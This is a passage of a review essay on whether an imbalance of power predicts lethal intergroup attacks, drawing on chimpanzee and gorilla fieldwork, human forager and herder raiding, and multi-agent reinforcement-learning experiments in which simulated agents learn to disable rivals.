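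The hypothesis would be much harder to defend if Western patrols had often attacked parties as strong as their own, or if large Central patrols had often found isolated Western chimpanzees and left them alone. Central males patrolled against the Western group from 2017 onwards, but observers recorded no killings by them. Perhaps the Western chimpanzees rarely travelled alone, or few Central males joined each patrol, either of which would be consistent with the hypothesis.

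### Where the hostility came from

The Western chimpanzees ran from the Central ones in 2015. Two years later, Western males attacked and badly injured the Central group's top-ranking male. The balance of strength between the two groups had probably not changed enough to explain the reversal. A respiratory epidemic in January 2017 killed four adult males, two of them Western, which if anything hurt the Western group more because it was smaller.

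The clearer change was in how the two sides treated each other. Before 2015, ten males who met a single male from the other cluster could have killed him with little risk, and such meetings must have been common because the community split up and came together again every day. Although Ngogo males occasionally killed one of their own, they carried out nothing like the later campaign. The chimpanzees' strength and the forest changed little, but once the males belonged to different groups, some began to hunt down others they had groomed and patrolled with for years.

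Ngogo provides the best evidence in the chimpanzee record that being able to attack with impunity is not enough to cause attacks. This fits Wrangham's full hypothesis, which also requires hostility between the groups. But hostility then explains much of the change at Ngogo, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why these two groups became hostile.

Sandel and his colleagues propose that changes in a social network can be enough to create new groups, and that collective violence can follow. They call this the relational dynamics hypothesis. Several events could have weakened the ties between the clusters. Five adult males and one adult female died in 2014, and the top-ranking male changed in 2015. One of the two Western males who died in the epidemic was among the last to keep up relations with the Central group.

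Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 comparison, told Mongabay that he doubted social ties were the whole explanation, because something must have caused them to change. He suggested competition over territory or good feeding areas, and also mentioned the males' ages and family relationships. Sandel's first impression was that food was not short, though his team is still studying the question. Either way, a social explanation is compatible with imbalance of power, because changing relationships could explain why the groups became enemies while local superiority could explain when a patrol attacks.

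The case also avoids two of the objections about human influence. The only earlier split of this kind that researchers recorded was at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where one side was thought to have killed all six adult males of the other. That case remained disputed partly because the researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees, whereas nobody fed those at Ngogo. Fear of observers is also unlikely to have put the Central group at a disadvantage, since both new groups came from a community that people had followed for 20 years.

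### Why numbers don't equal usable force

A community's territory benefits all its members. After the Ngogo expansion, every male who fathered offspring could benefit from the better conditions, whether or not he had patrolled. A male who stays behind saves energy, avoids injury, and may get a chance to mate while his rivals are away. If enough males stay behind, a large community can field only a small patrol.

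Suppose a quarter of the 30 Central males and nine of the 10 Western males were willing to join a risky patrol. The Central group could then send only seven or eight males, fewer than the Western group's nine, despite having three times as many males overall.

Whether a chimpanzee joins a patrol or fight depends partly on who else is going. Males at Ngogo were more likely to patrol with their maternal brothers and with males they often groomed, and those with more offspring in the community patrolled more. At Taï, chimpanzees joined in encounters with other groups when their close social partners did, according to an analysis of almost 500 encounters described in Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzee friends fight together to battle rivals*. Almost all the males in a small, closely bonded group might therefore join, as the cohesion explanation for the Western group requires.

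Conflict can also make a group more cohesive. *Intergroup competition enhances chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes verus) in-group cohesion* (2020) found that Taï communities split up less and formed larger parties in months when they patrolled more and met their neighbours more often. Cohesion measured during a conflict may therefore result from the fighting. The Western males' bonds are better evidence because observers recorded them before the fighting began.

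Location also affects which group wins. A larger group of white-faced capuchins, monkeys of Central and South America, can lose to a smaller one when they meet away from the larger group's home area. In a 2012 study, Margaret Crofoot and Ian Gilby played the sounds of intruders to wild capuchins and traced the larger groups' weakness to members who avoided the fight. The monkeys were more willing to respond near the centre of their own range, where they had more to lose, than at its edge. An attacking group is usually far from home, so counting its members overstates the force it can use.

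Chimpanzees seem to be an exception, since they regularly attack inside their neighbours' territory. This may be partly because a patrol includes only males who chose to come, whereas a capuchin group travels together, including its reluctant members.

### Safe attacks that didn't happen

Wilson and colleagues note that chimpanzee attackers sometimes took an infant from its mother but let the mother go, even though they seemed able to kill her too. This suggests that impunity and hostility together are not enough to produce killing, since animals with both should rarely let a victim go.

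*A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* (Drummond-Clarke, Fryns and colleagues, 2023) describes one such attack in Tanzania's Issa Valley in June 2020. A party of eight males, four of them adults, surrounded an unfamiliar female with an infant. Five of the males killed the infant, pushing the mother away as she repeatedly tried to take it back. She had a swollen eye and a cut, but the males let her leave.

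The female was alone, heavily outnumbered and almost certainly from another community. Her case contradicts the hypothesis if it means that chimpanzees will kill any outsider they can kill safely. A more careful version allows for differences in what the attackers gain. Killing a male removes a rival, and killing a male infant removes a future one, whereas an adult female might later join the attackers' community and bear their offspring. This version makes evolutionary sense, but it requires an observer to know a target's value to the attackers, as well as its weakness, to predict an attack.

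The Issa killing was the first that observers had seen in a savannah community. Such communities have few members spread over large ranges. The Issa community had 27 members in at least 39 square kilometres, or about 0.7 per square kilometre, compared with 4.5 at Ngogo. Savannah chimpanzees may have seemed peaceful less because they were tolerant than because neighbouring communities rarely met and researchers were rarely there when they did.

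Western chimpanzees, including those at Taï, are a better test. They are hostile to their neighbours and patrol their borders, yet they kill far less often than eastern chimpanzees. They also tend to travel in larger parties, and females often join encounters with other groups. Patrols should therefore find isolated victims less often, so the imbalance-of-power hypothesis would predict fewer killings. But Lemoine and colleagues point out that females may take part more because encounters there are less deadly.

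In 92 years of combined observation of four bonobo communities, Wilson and colleagues found one suspected killing. Bonobos travel in large mixed parties, so severe imbalances in numbers should be uncommon. But members of different groups also sometimes share food, and females form alliances across group boundaries. Since bonobos are less hostile and also have fewer chances to attack safely, their peacefulness can't show which difference matters more.

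Mountain gorillas allow a comparison over time. Most of their groups used to have only one adult male, but from the mid-1990s some groups in Rwanda grew much larger and came to include three or more. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski, 2016) describes three attacks by such groups on outside males, in 2004, 2010 and 2013. Groups of 26, 42 and nine gorillas, including females and young, surrounded a male and bit and hit him. One victim was found dead 12 days later with wounds that matched the attack. The other two attacks were on the same male, who survived both.

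Researchers had watched these gorillas since 1967 and had recorded nothing similar before the groups changed. Food grows all around the gorillas, so there was little competition for it. They more likely attacked because outside males kill infants and sometimes kill a group's leading male. The timing fits the idea that gorillas already had reason to attack such males and began to do so in groups once it was safe enough. Group attacks still carried some risk, since four of the attackers in 2004 had minor injuries.

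But an advantage in numbers didn't lead immediately to an attack. In 2004 the lone male had been near the group for 50 minutes, and the two sides had exchanged only threats, before a scream from the vegetation set off the assault. In 2013 observers watched for an hour before the group charged. Gorilla groups regularly meet solitary males, and most encounters end with displays or minor injuries. Observers recorded only three severe group attacks in about a decade, so groups probably held back on many occasions when they could have attacked safely. But the observers were with the gorillas for only about six hours a day and may have missed other attacks.

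The missing evidence is a record of ordinary meetings that gives the size of both parties and what each side did, even when nothing happened. Such a record is hard to compile because researchers can usually follow only one side. For this reason, the Taï study of territory size could not compare the communities' strength with that of all their neighbours. *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2023), a later study at Taï, had three years of simultaneous data on two neighbouring groups, and described the data as unique. Ngogo now offers another chance, because researchers know the animals on both sides of a border where the killing continues.

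## Raiding among human foragers and herders

Like chimpanzees, people raid their neighbours, but they also carry weapons, plan attacks days ahead, avenge their dead and make peace. Researchers can therefore use the human record, but not the chimpanzee record, to test whether attacks still happen when attackers face little immediate risk but the victims' relatives may retaliate later, or when an attack would end an agreement that both sides value.

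### The chimpanzee model

In *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, Wrangham and Glowacki (2012) tested what they call the chimpanzee model, which extends the imbalance-of-power hypothesis to humans. If the model is right, neighbouring groups of foragers should be constantly hostile, attack only when it is safe, and benefit from their attacks.

Many of the foragers anthropologists know best live beside much stronger farmers, herders or states, and may be peaceful for that reason. Wrangham and Glowacki left these out, along with foragers who had permanent villages or rode horses. They kept only nomadic hunter-gatherers who lived beside other nomadic hunter-gatherers. That left seven regions: the Andaman Islands, Australia, Tasmania, Tierra del Fuego, western Alaska, Canada with the Great Lakes, and New Guinea, where the records are very sparse.

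In the other six, they found reports of killings, fear of strangers or deserted border zones between separate societies, meaning groups with their own language and customs. But bands within one society alternated between raids and peace, and in western Alaska and parts of Australia even separate societies sometimes intermarried or formed alliances.

The prediction about safety fits the evidence better. Glowacki's *Myths About the Evolution of War* quotes an early ethnography of the Andaman Islands, according to which the larger of two parties that met by chance would attack the other. This is almost exactly what the imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts. But the ethnography gives only a general description, and as with the chimpanzees, nobody recorded how often a larger party let a smaller one go.

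Wrangham and Glowacki found no systematic review of whether attackers benefit, but they list several groups that gained land by raiding. In the nineteenth century the Jarawa, an Andamanese society, repeatedly raided the initially more numerous Bea and took over part of their territory. The smaller group was also the aggressor at Ngogo.

### How surprise makes up for numbers

Small groups can raid because they choose when to fight. Wilson and Glowacki (2017) describe the usual method in *Violent Cousins*. Raiders hide outside a settlement at night or in the early morning and wait for the first person or two to come out. They will kill almost any member of the enemy group, and they run before anyone can catch them.

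Suppose five raiders attack a camp with 20 fighting men. In an open battle under the square law, the camp would kill all five and lose less than one man on average. But if one man walks out alone at dawn, the raiders outnumber him five to one, and their average loss under the same law is about 0.1 of a fighter. Surprise reduces that loss further, since he may die before he can fight back. The other 19 men cannot help him until they wake up, find their weapons and locate the raiders.

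Weapons reduce the number of attackers needed to kill someone. Several chimpanzees usually have to hold a victim down, whereas one person with a bow can kill another from a distance. But weapons also make each defender more dangerous. In 13 Andamanese attacks that Wrangham and Glowacki cite, the attackers killed six people and wounded five, and return fire wounded two attackers. Darkness hides the raiders' approach and can also keep the camp from seeing how few they are.

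The main danger to raiders is therefore being seen before they attack. If the camp notices them on the way in, its men can set an ambush of their own, and the five raiders then face 20. The chance of being seen affects a raider's risk more than the ratio at the moment of attack does, and adding raiders may even increase that chance.

This helps to explain why attackers' losses vary so much. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, who farm as well as hunt, the complete raiding histories of 95 warriors record no attacker being killed or badly injured. In western Alaska, attackers won 40 of 58 recorded fights between societies and lost 16, and the winners usually massacred the losers. Survivors' memories may have distorted the Alaskan figures, but if they are roughly right, attacking was very risky.

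Human raiders thus seem to run greater risks than chimpanzees, which the chimpanzee model has difficulty explaining. Wrangham and Glowacki suggest that men accept dangers they would otherwise avoid because their societies honour brave warriors and ridicule timid ones. The rival explanation is that humans evolved a greater willingness to take risks for their group. Wrangham and Glowacki found no accounts of foragers deliberately sacrificing themselves in war, which slightly favours the cultural explanation. But some of the raiders who died may have wrongly expected a safe attack, which would fit the chimpanzee model.

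### Revenge as a delayed cost

Although no Waorani raider in those histories died while attacking, violence caused 54% of male deaths and 39% of female deaths over five generations. Attackers faced little risk during a raid, but the victims' relatives could retaliate later with just as little risk. A weaker group can also retaliate this way, since it needs only a few people and a chance to catch an enemy alone.

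Glowacki (2024) explains in *The evolution of peace* why the threat of revenge often doesn't deter raids. The victims' relatives usually don't know who carried out the attack, so they kill any member of the attackers' group. The raiders therefore run little more risk than people who stayed at home, but they keep the status or loot from the raid.

If five men from a community of 500 carry out a raid, and the revenge kills two people from that community at random, each raider has a 0.4% chance of being killed. On average, the five raiders together bear only 1% of the community's loss. A raid can therefore be worthwhile for the men who join it even when it leaves their group much worse off.

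Revenge deters better when the victims know whom to blame. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that two Waorani men took part in or provoked the vast majority of raids until others killed them in revenge. Even in this case, the revenge came too late to prevent most of the raids.

### How much forager killing is raiding?

In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) dispute that foragers regularly form coalitions to kill their neighbours. They argue that war is unlikely in mobile bands because groups are small, relatives are spread across neighbouring bands, nobody can order others to fight, there is little to plunder, and people who quarrel can move apart.

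One study used published ratings to select 21 mobile forager societies from a standard cross-cultural sample, to avoid choosing favorable cases. It recorded every killing in the main early ethnographies of each society and found 148 lethal events, almost half of them among the Tiwi of northern Australia.

| Reason for the deaths | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dispute | 24 | 50 | 74 |
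| Dispute between groups | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Feud between families | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Execution of a group member or outsider | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Accident or starvation | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 69 | 79 | 148 |

The personal disputes included jealousy, insults, stolen honey and revenge on a particular killer. Where the sources clearly identified those involved, 55% of the events had one killer and one victim. In ten of the societies, no event involved more than one killer. Disputes between groups made up 34% of the events, but only 15% when the Tiwi were excluded. Two events were over borders or resources. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killings were homicides, a few were feuds, and only a minority were war.

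Glowacki replies that 34% is already a large share, and that it rises to 43% if the 13 killings that Fry and Söderberg classed as family feuds or executions of outsiders are included. His more serious objection is that their data leave out descriptions of war that gave no clear number of dead. For the Yukaghir of Siberia, the data include only one event, a case of cannibalism during starvation. Yet the ethnography Fry and Söderberg used also describes villages that kept watch against raids, and an attack in which raiders killed a watchman and sleeping warriors.

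The economist Samuel Bowles, whose earlier work Fry and Söderberg had criticised, points out in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013) that their data omit the Jarawa's killing of four members of other Andamanese tribes between 1872 and 1902. The ethnography that reports these deaths is among Fry and Söderberg's sources. Bowles adds that all 21 societies were under at least the formal authority of a state when anthropologists studied them, which would have suppressed raiding.

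Bowles also rejects using motives to separate homicide from war. He argues that if several members of one group cooperate to kill a member of another, the evolutionary effect is the same whether they act out of jealousy or to gain land. His own theory depends on the share of all deaths caused by conflict between groups, which he puts at about 14% on average in his sample. Such a share could affect evolution even if most killings had personal motives.

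The count is good evidence that foragers often kill for personal reasons. It is weaker evidence that they seldom raided, because wars are missing from it. It also can't show whether raiders preferred easy targets, since it doesn't compare the two sides' strength or include the times when people decided not to attack.

Archaeology can't fill these gaps. Glowacki notes that very few intact human skeletons survive from before about 15,000 years ago, especially in Africa. Many wounds also leave no trace on the skeleton. In one study of people killed or injured by arrows in the nineteenth century, only one arrow in three damaged bone. An ambush usually leaves a single body, as an ordinary murder does. At Nataruk in Kenya, archaeologists found the remains of 27 people who lived roughly 10,000 years ago, and ten of the 12 skeletons that were still in one piece had lethal injuries. Some researchers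 dispute that this was a massacre, and even if it was, we can't tell from the bones how many attackers there were.

### Peace through weakness

Both sides in this dispute mainly ask whether peaceful foragers with powerful neighbours belong in the sample. Wrangham and Glowacki judged that at least 13 of the 21 nomadic forager societies Fry had earlier listed as peaceful were militarily or politically subordinate to farmers, herders or states. Excluding such groups makes sense for studying how foragers lived before agriculture, but they are among the most useful cases for studying the effects of unequal strength.

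The Semai of Malaysia are well known as a peaceful people. They lost land to the Malays, who had better technology, and retreated into the hills. According to Glowacki, they teach their children to fear strangers and regard fighting back as useless. One Semai man told an ethnographer that the Semai would drive the Malays off their land if they had weapons. The large gap in strength led to very little mutual fighting, but the stronger side still took what it wanted. Force played some part in this, since earlier defeats had probably taught the Semai to give way.

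### Planned and reactive aggression

Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, an immediate response to a threat or provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned and lets the attacker choose the target and the moment. A killing during a quarrel is usually reactive, while an ambush at dawn is proactive.

Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, argues that humans have become less prone to reactive aggression but are unusually good at planned killing. He describes cases in which group members secretly agree to kill one of their own, often a bully. Because language lets them plan the killing so that the victim cannot gather allies, they can kill even the strongest man in the group at little risk to themselves. Wrangham proposes that such killings helped to weed out hot-tempered individuals over about 300,000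 years, but he concedes that nobody knows how common they were in the distant past.

The distinction between planned and reactive aggression matters because only planned aggression should depend closely on the risk to the attacker. A planner can wait until the target is alone, while someone who lashes out in an argument may hit a stronger rival. If researchers count both kinds together, they will underestimate how much risk affects planned attacks. Many of the personal disputes in Fry and Söderberg's data may have been reactive, so we wouldn't expect them to depend on differences in strength.

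Real attacks don't always fit a single category. A revenge raid begins with a provocation, but the avengers choose when to strike. Trespass seems to have caused 11 of 13 attacks by the Jarawa on the Bea, and these attacks were apparently spontaneous. Yet Jarawa hunting parties had a policy of attacking whenever they had the advantage of surprise, so even a spontaneous attack could follow a rule made in advance.

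### When staying at home is costly

Foragers can usually leave a raid if they dislike the odds, and raiding parties sometimes turn back because their members lose their nerve. The Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa, make it harder to leave. They have no central government, yet their raiding parties contain several hundred warriors, most of whom are neither relatives nor everyday companions.

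*Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) analyses a representative sample of 88 recent Turkana raids. Warriors faced a substantial risk of death, and some deserted or hung back. Their communities punished those who did, including with collective beatings.

Glowacki cites the same work as evidence that raiders face very little risk. The two descriptions are compatible if one refers to a single raid and the other to a lifetime of raiding. A man with a 1% chance of dying in each raid would have about a 26% chance of dying over 30 raids.

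Punishing warriors who stay at home changes their decision without making the raid any safer. A warrior might value his share of the captured livestock at two cows and consider the danger as bad as losing three. Joining would leave him one cow worse off, so he would rather stay at home. But if staying at home brings a beating he considers as bad as losing two cows, joining becomes the better choice. The raid can then go ahead even though every warrior would prefer that it didn't.

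Punishment can deter desertion only if people are willing to punish. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, gave Turkana participants short descriptions of imagined situations. Participants disapproved of people who failed to punish deserters and of people who punished irresponsibly. Such attitudes may explain why individuals take the trouble to punish when they could leave it to someone else.

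Communities can also punish men for attacking. Glowacki describes about 150 young Daasanach men in southwest Ethiopia who planned to go to war. When the plan became known, men of the other age groups beat them with sticks until they gave it up. The attack may have been no more dangerous than others that went ahead, but the young men now also had to consider punishment by their own community.

### Making peace with a stronger or weaker neighbour

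According to Glowacki, peace is hard to achieve in small-scale societies because one person can start a conflict but ending it requires almost everyone to cooperate. A few raiders gain status or loot, while the rest of their group face revenge, lose trade and avoid land near the border. Lasting peace therefore requires benefits that people would lose by fighting, rules against attacking outsiders, and a way to settle a killing before it leads to another.

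Trade provides such benefits. Suppose a strong group could seize goods worth 10 from a weaker one, with losses worth 1, but would then lose trade worth 3 a year. The raid's net gain is 9, the same as three years of trade. A group that expects to trade for more than three years gains more by leaving its neighbour alone, even though it would lose little in the attack and would certainly win.

Marriage can have a similar effect, since it gives potential raiders relatives among their potential victims. In the Andamans, bands of the same society married each other, hunted together, adopted each other's children and made peace after raids. Separate societies there did none of these things, and the hostility between them lasted.

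These are correlations, and causation may run the other way. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* notes that trade between groups often results from peace rather than causing it, because trade works best where people already trust each other. Trade may then help preserve a peace that began for other reasons.

The killer's group offers the victim's relatives compensation in livestock, goods or sometimes a person, so that they will not retaliate. After one death among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, people slaughtered about 100 pigs and distributed money. Among the Curripaco of South America, members of one lineage executed their own kinsman after he had killed someone, to show the other side that they did not support him. But among the Kalinga of the Philippines, the victim's relatives often took the payment and killed someone anyway.

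A stronger group has a reason to compensate a weaker one only if the weaker group can harm it or has something to offer. Even a small group can harm a larger one by ambushing and killing people who are alone. If the weaker group poses no threat and has nothing to offer, it may get no compensation. Glowacki doesn't call the resulting lack of fighting peace, because he reserves the word for good relations that don't depend on the threat of violence.

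A third party stronger than both sides can also stop the cycle. Glowacki finds that raiding between small-scale societies often fell sharply after a state took control of them, although states frequently used violence to do so. The Australian government ended Tiwi raids in 1912, and some older Tiwi later described this as a blessing.

Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham (2020), in *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, argue that war is a strategy coalitions of men use to gain and defend resources, rather than the product of a single instinct. This strategy varies with technology, institutions and economic relations, and peace can emerge when both groups gain from dealing with each other. On this view, people can have an evolved tendency to exploit safe opportunities and still leave them alone for long periods.

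The Daasanach and their neighbours the Hamar had one such period in 2011. In August they buried weapons at a peace meeting, visited each other, traded and grazed their animals along the shared border. Tension over grazing land then grew. On 17 September a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man dead at a watering hole both groups were using, and the shared grazing ended. A week later, five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach man tending cattle. Killing a lone herder had been just as easy in August, when the two groups met regularly and had little fear of attack.

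## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents that can disable each other

Researchers can make one simulated agent stronger, leave the others unchanged and see which ones attack, which they can't do with chimpanzee communities. Simulations also record every meeting in which no agent attacked, information that the animal and human evidence mostly lacks. Most of the agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement, so they tend to learn to attack only when attacking increases their reward.

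### When firing the beam pays

In Gathering, an apple-picking game that Leibo and colleagues built, two agents play for 1,000 steps. At each step an agent moves one square, turns, fires a beam straight ahead or stands still. Apples grow back after a fixed delay, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a fixed time. Since a hit changes neither agent's score, an attacker loses only the time it could have spent picking apples.

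The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer.

Suppose the grid yields one apple every five steps, which the two agents share equally, and that chasing a rival and hitting it twice takes ten steps. The attacker gives up about one apple during those ten steps. It gains five extra apples if the rival then stays out for 50 steps, but only half an apple, less than it gave up, if the rival returns after five. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, removing the rival gains the attacker nothing, however long the rival stays out. In the most plentiful settings, even agents that gave great weight to future rewards did not learn to attack.

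A longer removal time gives the winner more time alone with the apples, which raises V, the value of winning, in the condition p × V > C. The result sounds odd because Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", and a higher cost should discourage conflict. A longer removal also makes being hit worse, but an agent that never fires can be hit too, so much of that risk doesn't come from attacking and isn't part of C. The experiment therefore shows that agents attack more for a larger prize, but not how they respond when C falls.

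The experiment also varied the agents' abilities. Agents with larger networks fired more. So did agents that put more weight on later rewards, probably because the apples come some time after the shot. But agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less. The researchers' explanation is that extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. Greater ability can therefore favour the defender, depending on which skill it improves.

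In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting together is harder than hunting alone because a wolf has to find its partner first or wait for it beside the prey. Larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was hunting together in Wolfpack and shooting in Gathering.

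Both players always had networks of the same size, so these comparisons varied the pair's capability but not the gap between the two players. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation at a much larger scale. Its populations grew to more than 60,000 agents, which had no rewards and changed only through mutation and reproduction. An attack killed every agent in a block of nine squares in front of the attacker, which could then eat what the dead agents had been carrying. Agents with vision evolved better attacking behaviour than agents without it, but in each population either all agents had vision or none did.

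### One armed agent among twelve

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to a direct test. Twelve agents play a commons game in which apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of producing a new apple if more than four apples are left within two squares of it. The chance falls to 1% if one or two are left, and to zero if none are. If agents pick every apple in an area, no more grow there for the rest of the episode. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps, again with no points for either side.

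In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam, and it learned to use the beam to keep the others out of a territory. It roamed over a smaller part of the map than the unarmed agents and collected more apples. Inside its territory it picked slowly enough for the apples to grow back, while the other eleven stripped most of the remaining map. Its larger harvest thus came partly from force and partly from restraint, which benefited it only because no other agent could take the apples it left.

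The armed agent had something to fight over and faced no risk of being shot, and it used force, as the imbalance-of-power hypothesis would predict. But it guarded one area instead of chasing the others across the map, presumably because it would have collected fewer apples if it had chased them.

Perolat and colleagues report how much the armed agent earned and how widely it roamed, but not how often it fired. The unarmed agents may have learned to stay away, so that it seldom fired and its behavior was mostly extraction. They may instead have kept coming near it and being shot, which would mean a high attack rate. The armed agent could earn the same in both cases.

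When all twelve agents had beams, their behaviour went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, they learned to head for dense clusters of apples and stopped firing, because firing brought them no benefit. Then they became so good at picking apples that they used them up about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, which left more for themselves, and they later fired even when apples were more plentiful.

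As the shooting spread, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Because several agents were out of the game at any time, the apples could grow back. In runs without the beam, agents often exhausted the supply before the episode ended. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a version of this game called Harvest, likewise attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

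### Why the two conditions don't give comparable attack rates

The peace metric, which is the average number of agents in play at each step, fell steadily in the third phase. But it counts time spent out of the game, so it depends on how many agents can shoot as well as how often each one does. This makes it hard to use the metric to compare how violent the game was with one armed agent and with twelve.

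Suppose every armed agent hits someone once in every 50 steps that it is in play. If only one of the twelve agents has a beam, an average of 0.5 agents are out of play, and the peace metric is 11.5. If all twelve have beams, about four are out of play, and the metric is 8. The second group looks far more violent, although armed agents attack at the same rate in both.

Arming eleven more agents removes the capability gap, but it also raises total firepower twelvefold and exposes the first agent to return fire. The supply of apples changes too. Shooting preserved it when every agent was armed, but when only one was, the unarmed agents destroyed most of it. Scarcity alone makes agents fire more in both games, so even a recorded difference in attack rates might have come from the change in apple supply.

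Perolat and colleagues also combined agents that used the beam with agents that didn't, in varying proportions. After 3,000 episodes of training, the users earned more on average than the non-users in every combination. Once more than five agents were non-users, each further switch from user to non-user raised the earnings of the remaining users and lowered those of the other non-users, so having the beam was worth more when fewer others had it. Average earnings across all agents were highest with seven non-users, but each agent would have gained by using the beam.

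Other groups mixed fast agents with slow ones, and agents whose networks had two layers of 32 units with agents whose networks had a single layer of five. Capability therefore varied within these groups, but the published comparisons cover earnings, not who fired at whom. A fast agent can earn more without firing more, simply by reaching the apples first.

Equally strong agents can also end up with unequal earnings, so higher earnings alone don't show that an agent had a better weapon. In another set of runs, all the agents were armed, but walls divided the map into regions. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep the others out took most of the apples. Its lead later faded on a map with equal regions but lasted on a map with one richer region. No such lead appeared when the regions had several entrances or the map had no walls.

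### Widening the gap by degrees

Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, varied the size of the capability gap directly. Their model has 20 learning agents and no grid or beam. In each round, every agent visits another, and both choose either to be aggressive or to give way. Each agent has a rank, and when both are aggressive, the higher-ranked one receives a payoff f, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

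| An agent's reward | Opponent is aggressive | Opponent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is aggressive | f if it has the higher rank, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Agent gives way | 0.4 | 0.6 |

When f is below 0.4, even the top-ranked agent does better by giving way to an aggressive opponent. The agents settle on a convention that avoids fights, such as the visitor being aggressive and the host giving way. Once f reaches 0.4, aggression is the top agent's best choice whatever its opponent does, and it stops following the convention. At about 0.7 the convention collapses, and the top half of the agents are always aggressive while the bottom half always give way.

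That outcome combines more attacks by the strong with more extraction from the weak. Mutual fighting also rose, from almost none while the convention held to 31% of interactions after high-ranking agents abandoned it. An agent in this version knew whether it was host or visitor but didn't adjust its behaviour to the rank of the agent it met, so two strong agents fought whenever chance paired them. The rise therefore may not contradict the idea that unequal opponents fight less. Agents that do distinguish between opponents can learn a pecking order, the subject of *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024).

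When agents could learn whom to visit, they visited those they outranked and avoided those who outranked them, so fights became rare. The proportion of bullies, agents that were always aggressive, peaked at about 20% when f was 0.7 and fell to about 15% at 0.9, where the gap was widest. When rank also depended on past earnings, bullies lost their visitors, earned less and sank in rank until they became cooperative again.

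Raising f in the model widens the gap, but it also makes fights less wasteful for the pair as a whole, because the winner gets more while the loser still gets nothing. An experimenter could avoid this by keeping the sum of the two payoffs constant. If a fight between equals gave 0.3 to each, and a fight between unequals gave 0.3 + g to the stronger and 0.3 − g to the weaker, the stronger side would still prefer fighting to giving way once g passed 0.1. The first bullies would therefore still appear, though the later collapse might come at a different point or not at all.

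*A normative theory of social conflict* (2023) also derives a threshold for pairs of agents that choose between attacking and defending. The best policy is to attack only when the opponent's strength relative to the agent's own is below this threshold.

### Unequal bodies and unequal beams

Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, trained groups of four simulated fish that compete for food and use electric fields to find it and each other. A fish's size sets its top speed, and any fish can bite a neighbour at close range. The biter gets no reward for a successful bite, only a small penalty. The victim also loses points, but a large fish bitten by a small one loses fewer than a small fish bitten by a large one.

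After training, larger fish bit smaller ones more than smaller ones bit them, and in chases the larger fish was usually the pursuer. In another test, one fish started on a patch of food and a second arrived from elsewhere. Larger newcomers swam straight to the patch and displaced the resident, while newcomers of equal size often shared it. Smaller newcomers took a less direct route and got less food.

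One would expect this pattern if low risk encourages attack, since a large fish has less to lose when its victim bites back. But larger fish are also faster, which helps them reach food without fighting. Singh and colleagues also chose one policy from 20 training runs, partly because larger fish ate more under it. Their criteria didn't include biting, but a policy in which large fish drive small ones away from food would score well on them. The size difference might also only determine which fish bites, without making an unequal pair bite more in total than an equal one.

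The fish have a long-range sense that picks up their neighbours' electric pulses and reveals each sender's direction and size. When the researchers switched it off, the fish bit more and came closer together, although they ate about as much as before. Small fish may have been using the sense to avoid large ones, but it also tells a fish where its neighbours are, so the increase in biting may have come from more accidental meetings.

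In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents on Harvest, five armed with the standard beam and five with a wider one. When agents pursued only their own rewards, conflict was high, and the wide-beam agents were more effective at removing others.

That result is close to what a test of the claim needs, but the researchers counted hits, not shots. If both kinds of agent fired ten times, and the wide beam hit six times and the standard beam three, the wide-beam agents would appear twice as aggressive despite attacking equally often. Widening five beams also raises the total firepower. The symmetric version of the game has ten standard agents, and without a group of ten wide-beam agents, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the capability gap rather than the added firepower.

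In another version, all the beams were the same, but five agents earned half a point per apple and five earned one and a half. The low earners shot others more. This difference more likely comes from how the learning algorithm handles smaller rewards than from low earners having more reason to attack. Halving all of an agent's rewards doesn't change which policy is best for it, because the apples it wins by attacking and the apples it misses while aiming lose value in the same proportion.

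Demir and colleagues then added a penalty for unequal earnings, a common method for making agents more cooperative. Under one form of it, high and low earners hit others equally often, but high earners spent more time out of the game, which indicates that low earners were targeting them. Removing a high earner narrowed the difference in earnings and so reduced the penalty, which gave low earners a new reason to attack.

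The researchers removed this incentive by comparing each agent's earnings with its own usual range instead of with other agents' raw earnings. They made the same change in the version with unequal beams, and also weighted the fairness penalty more heavily for wide-beam agents. Conflict fell and the two groups earned similar amounts, even though their beams were as unequal as before.

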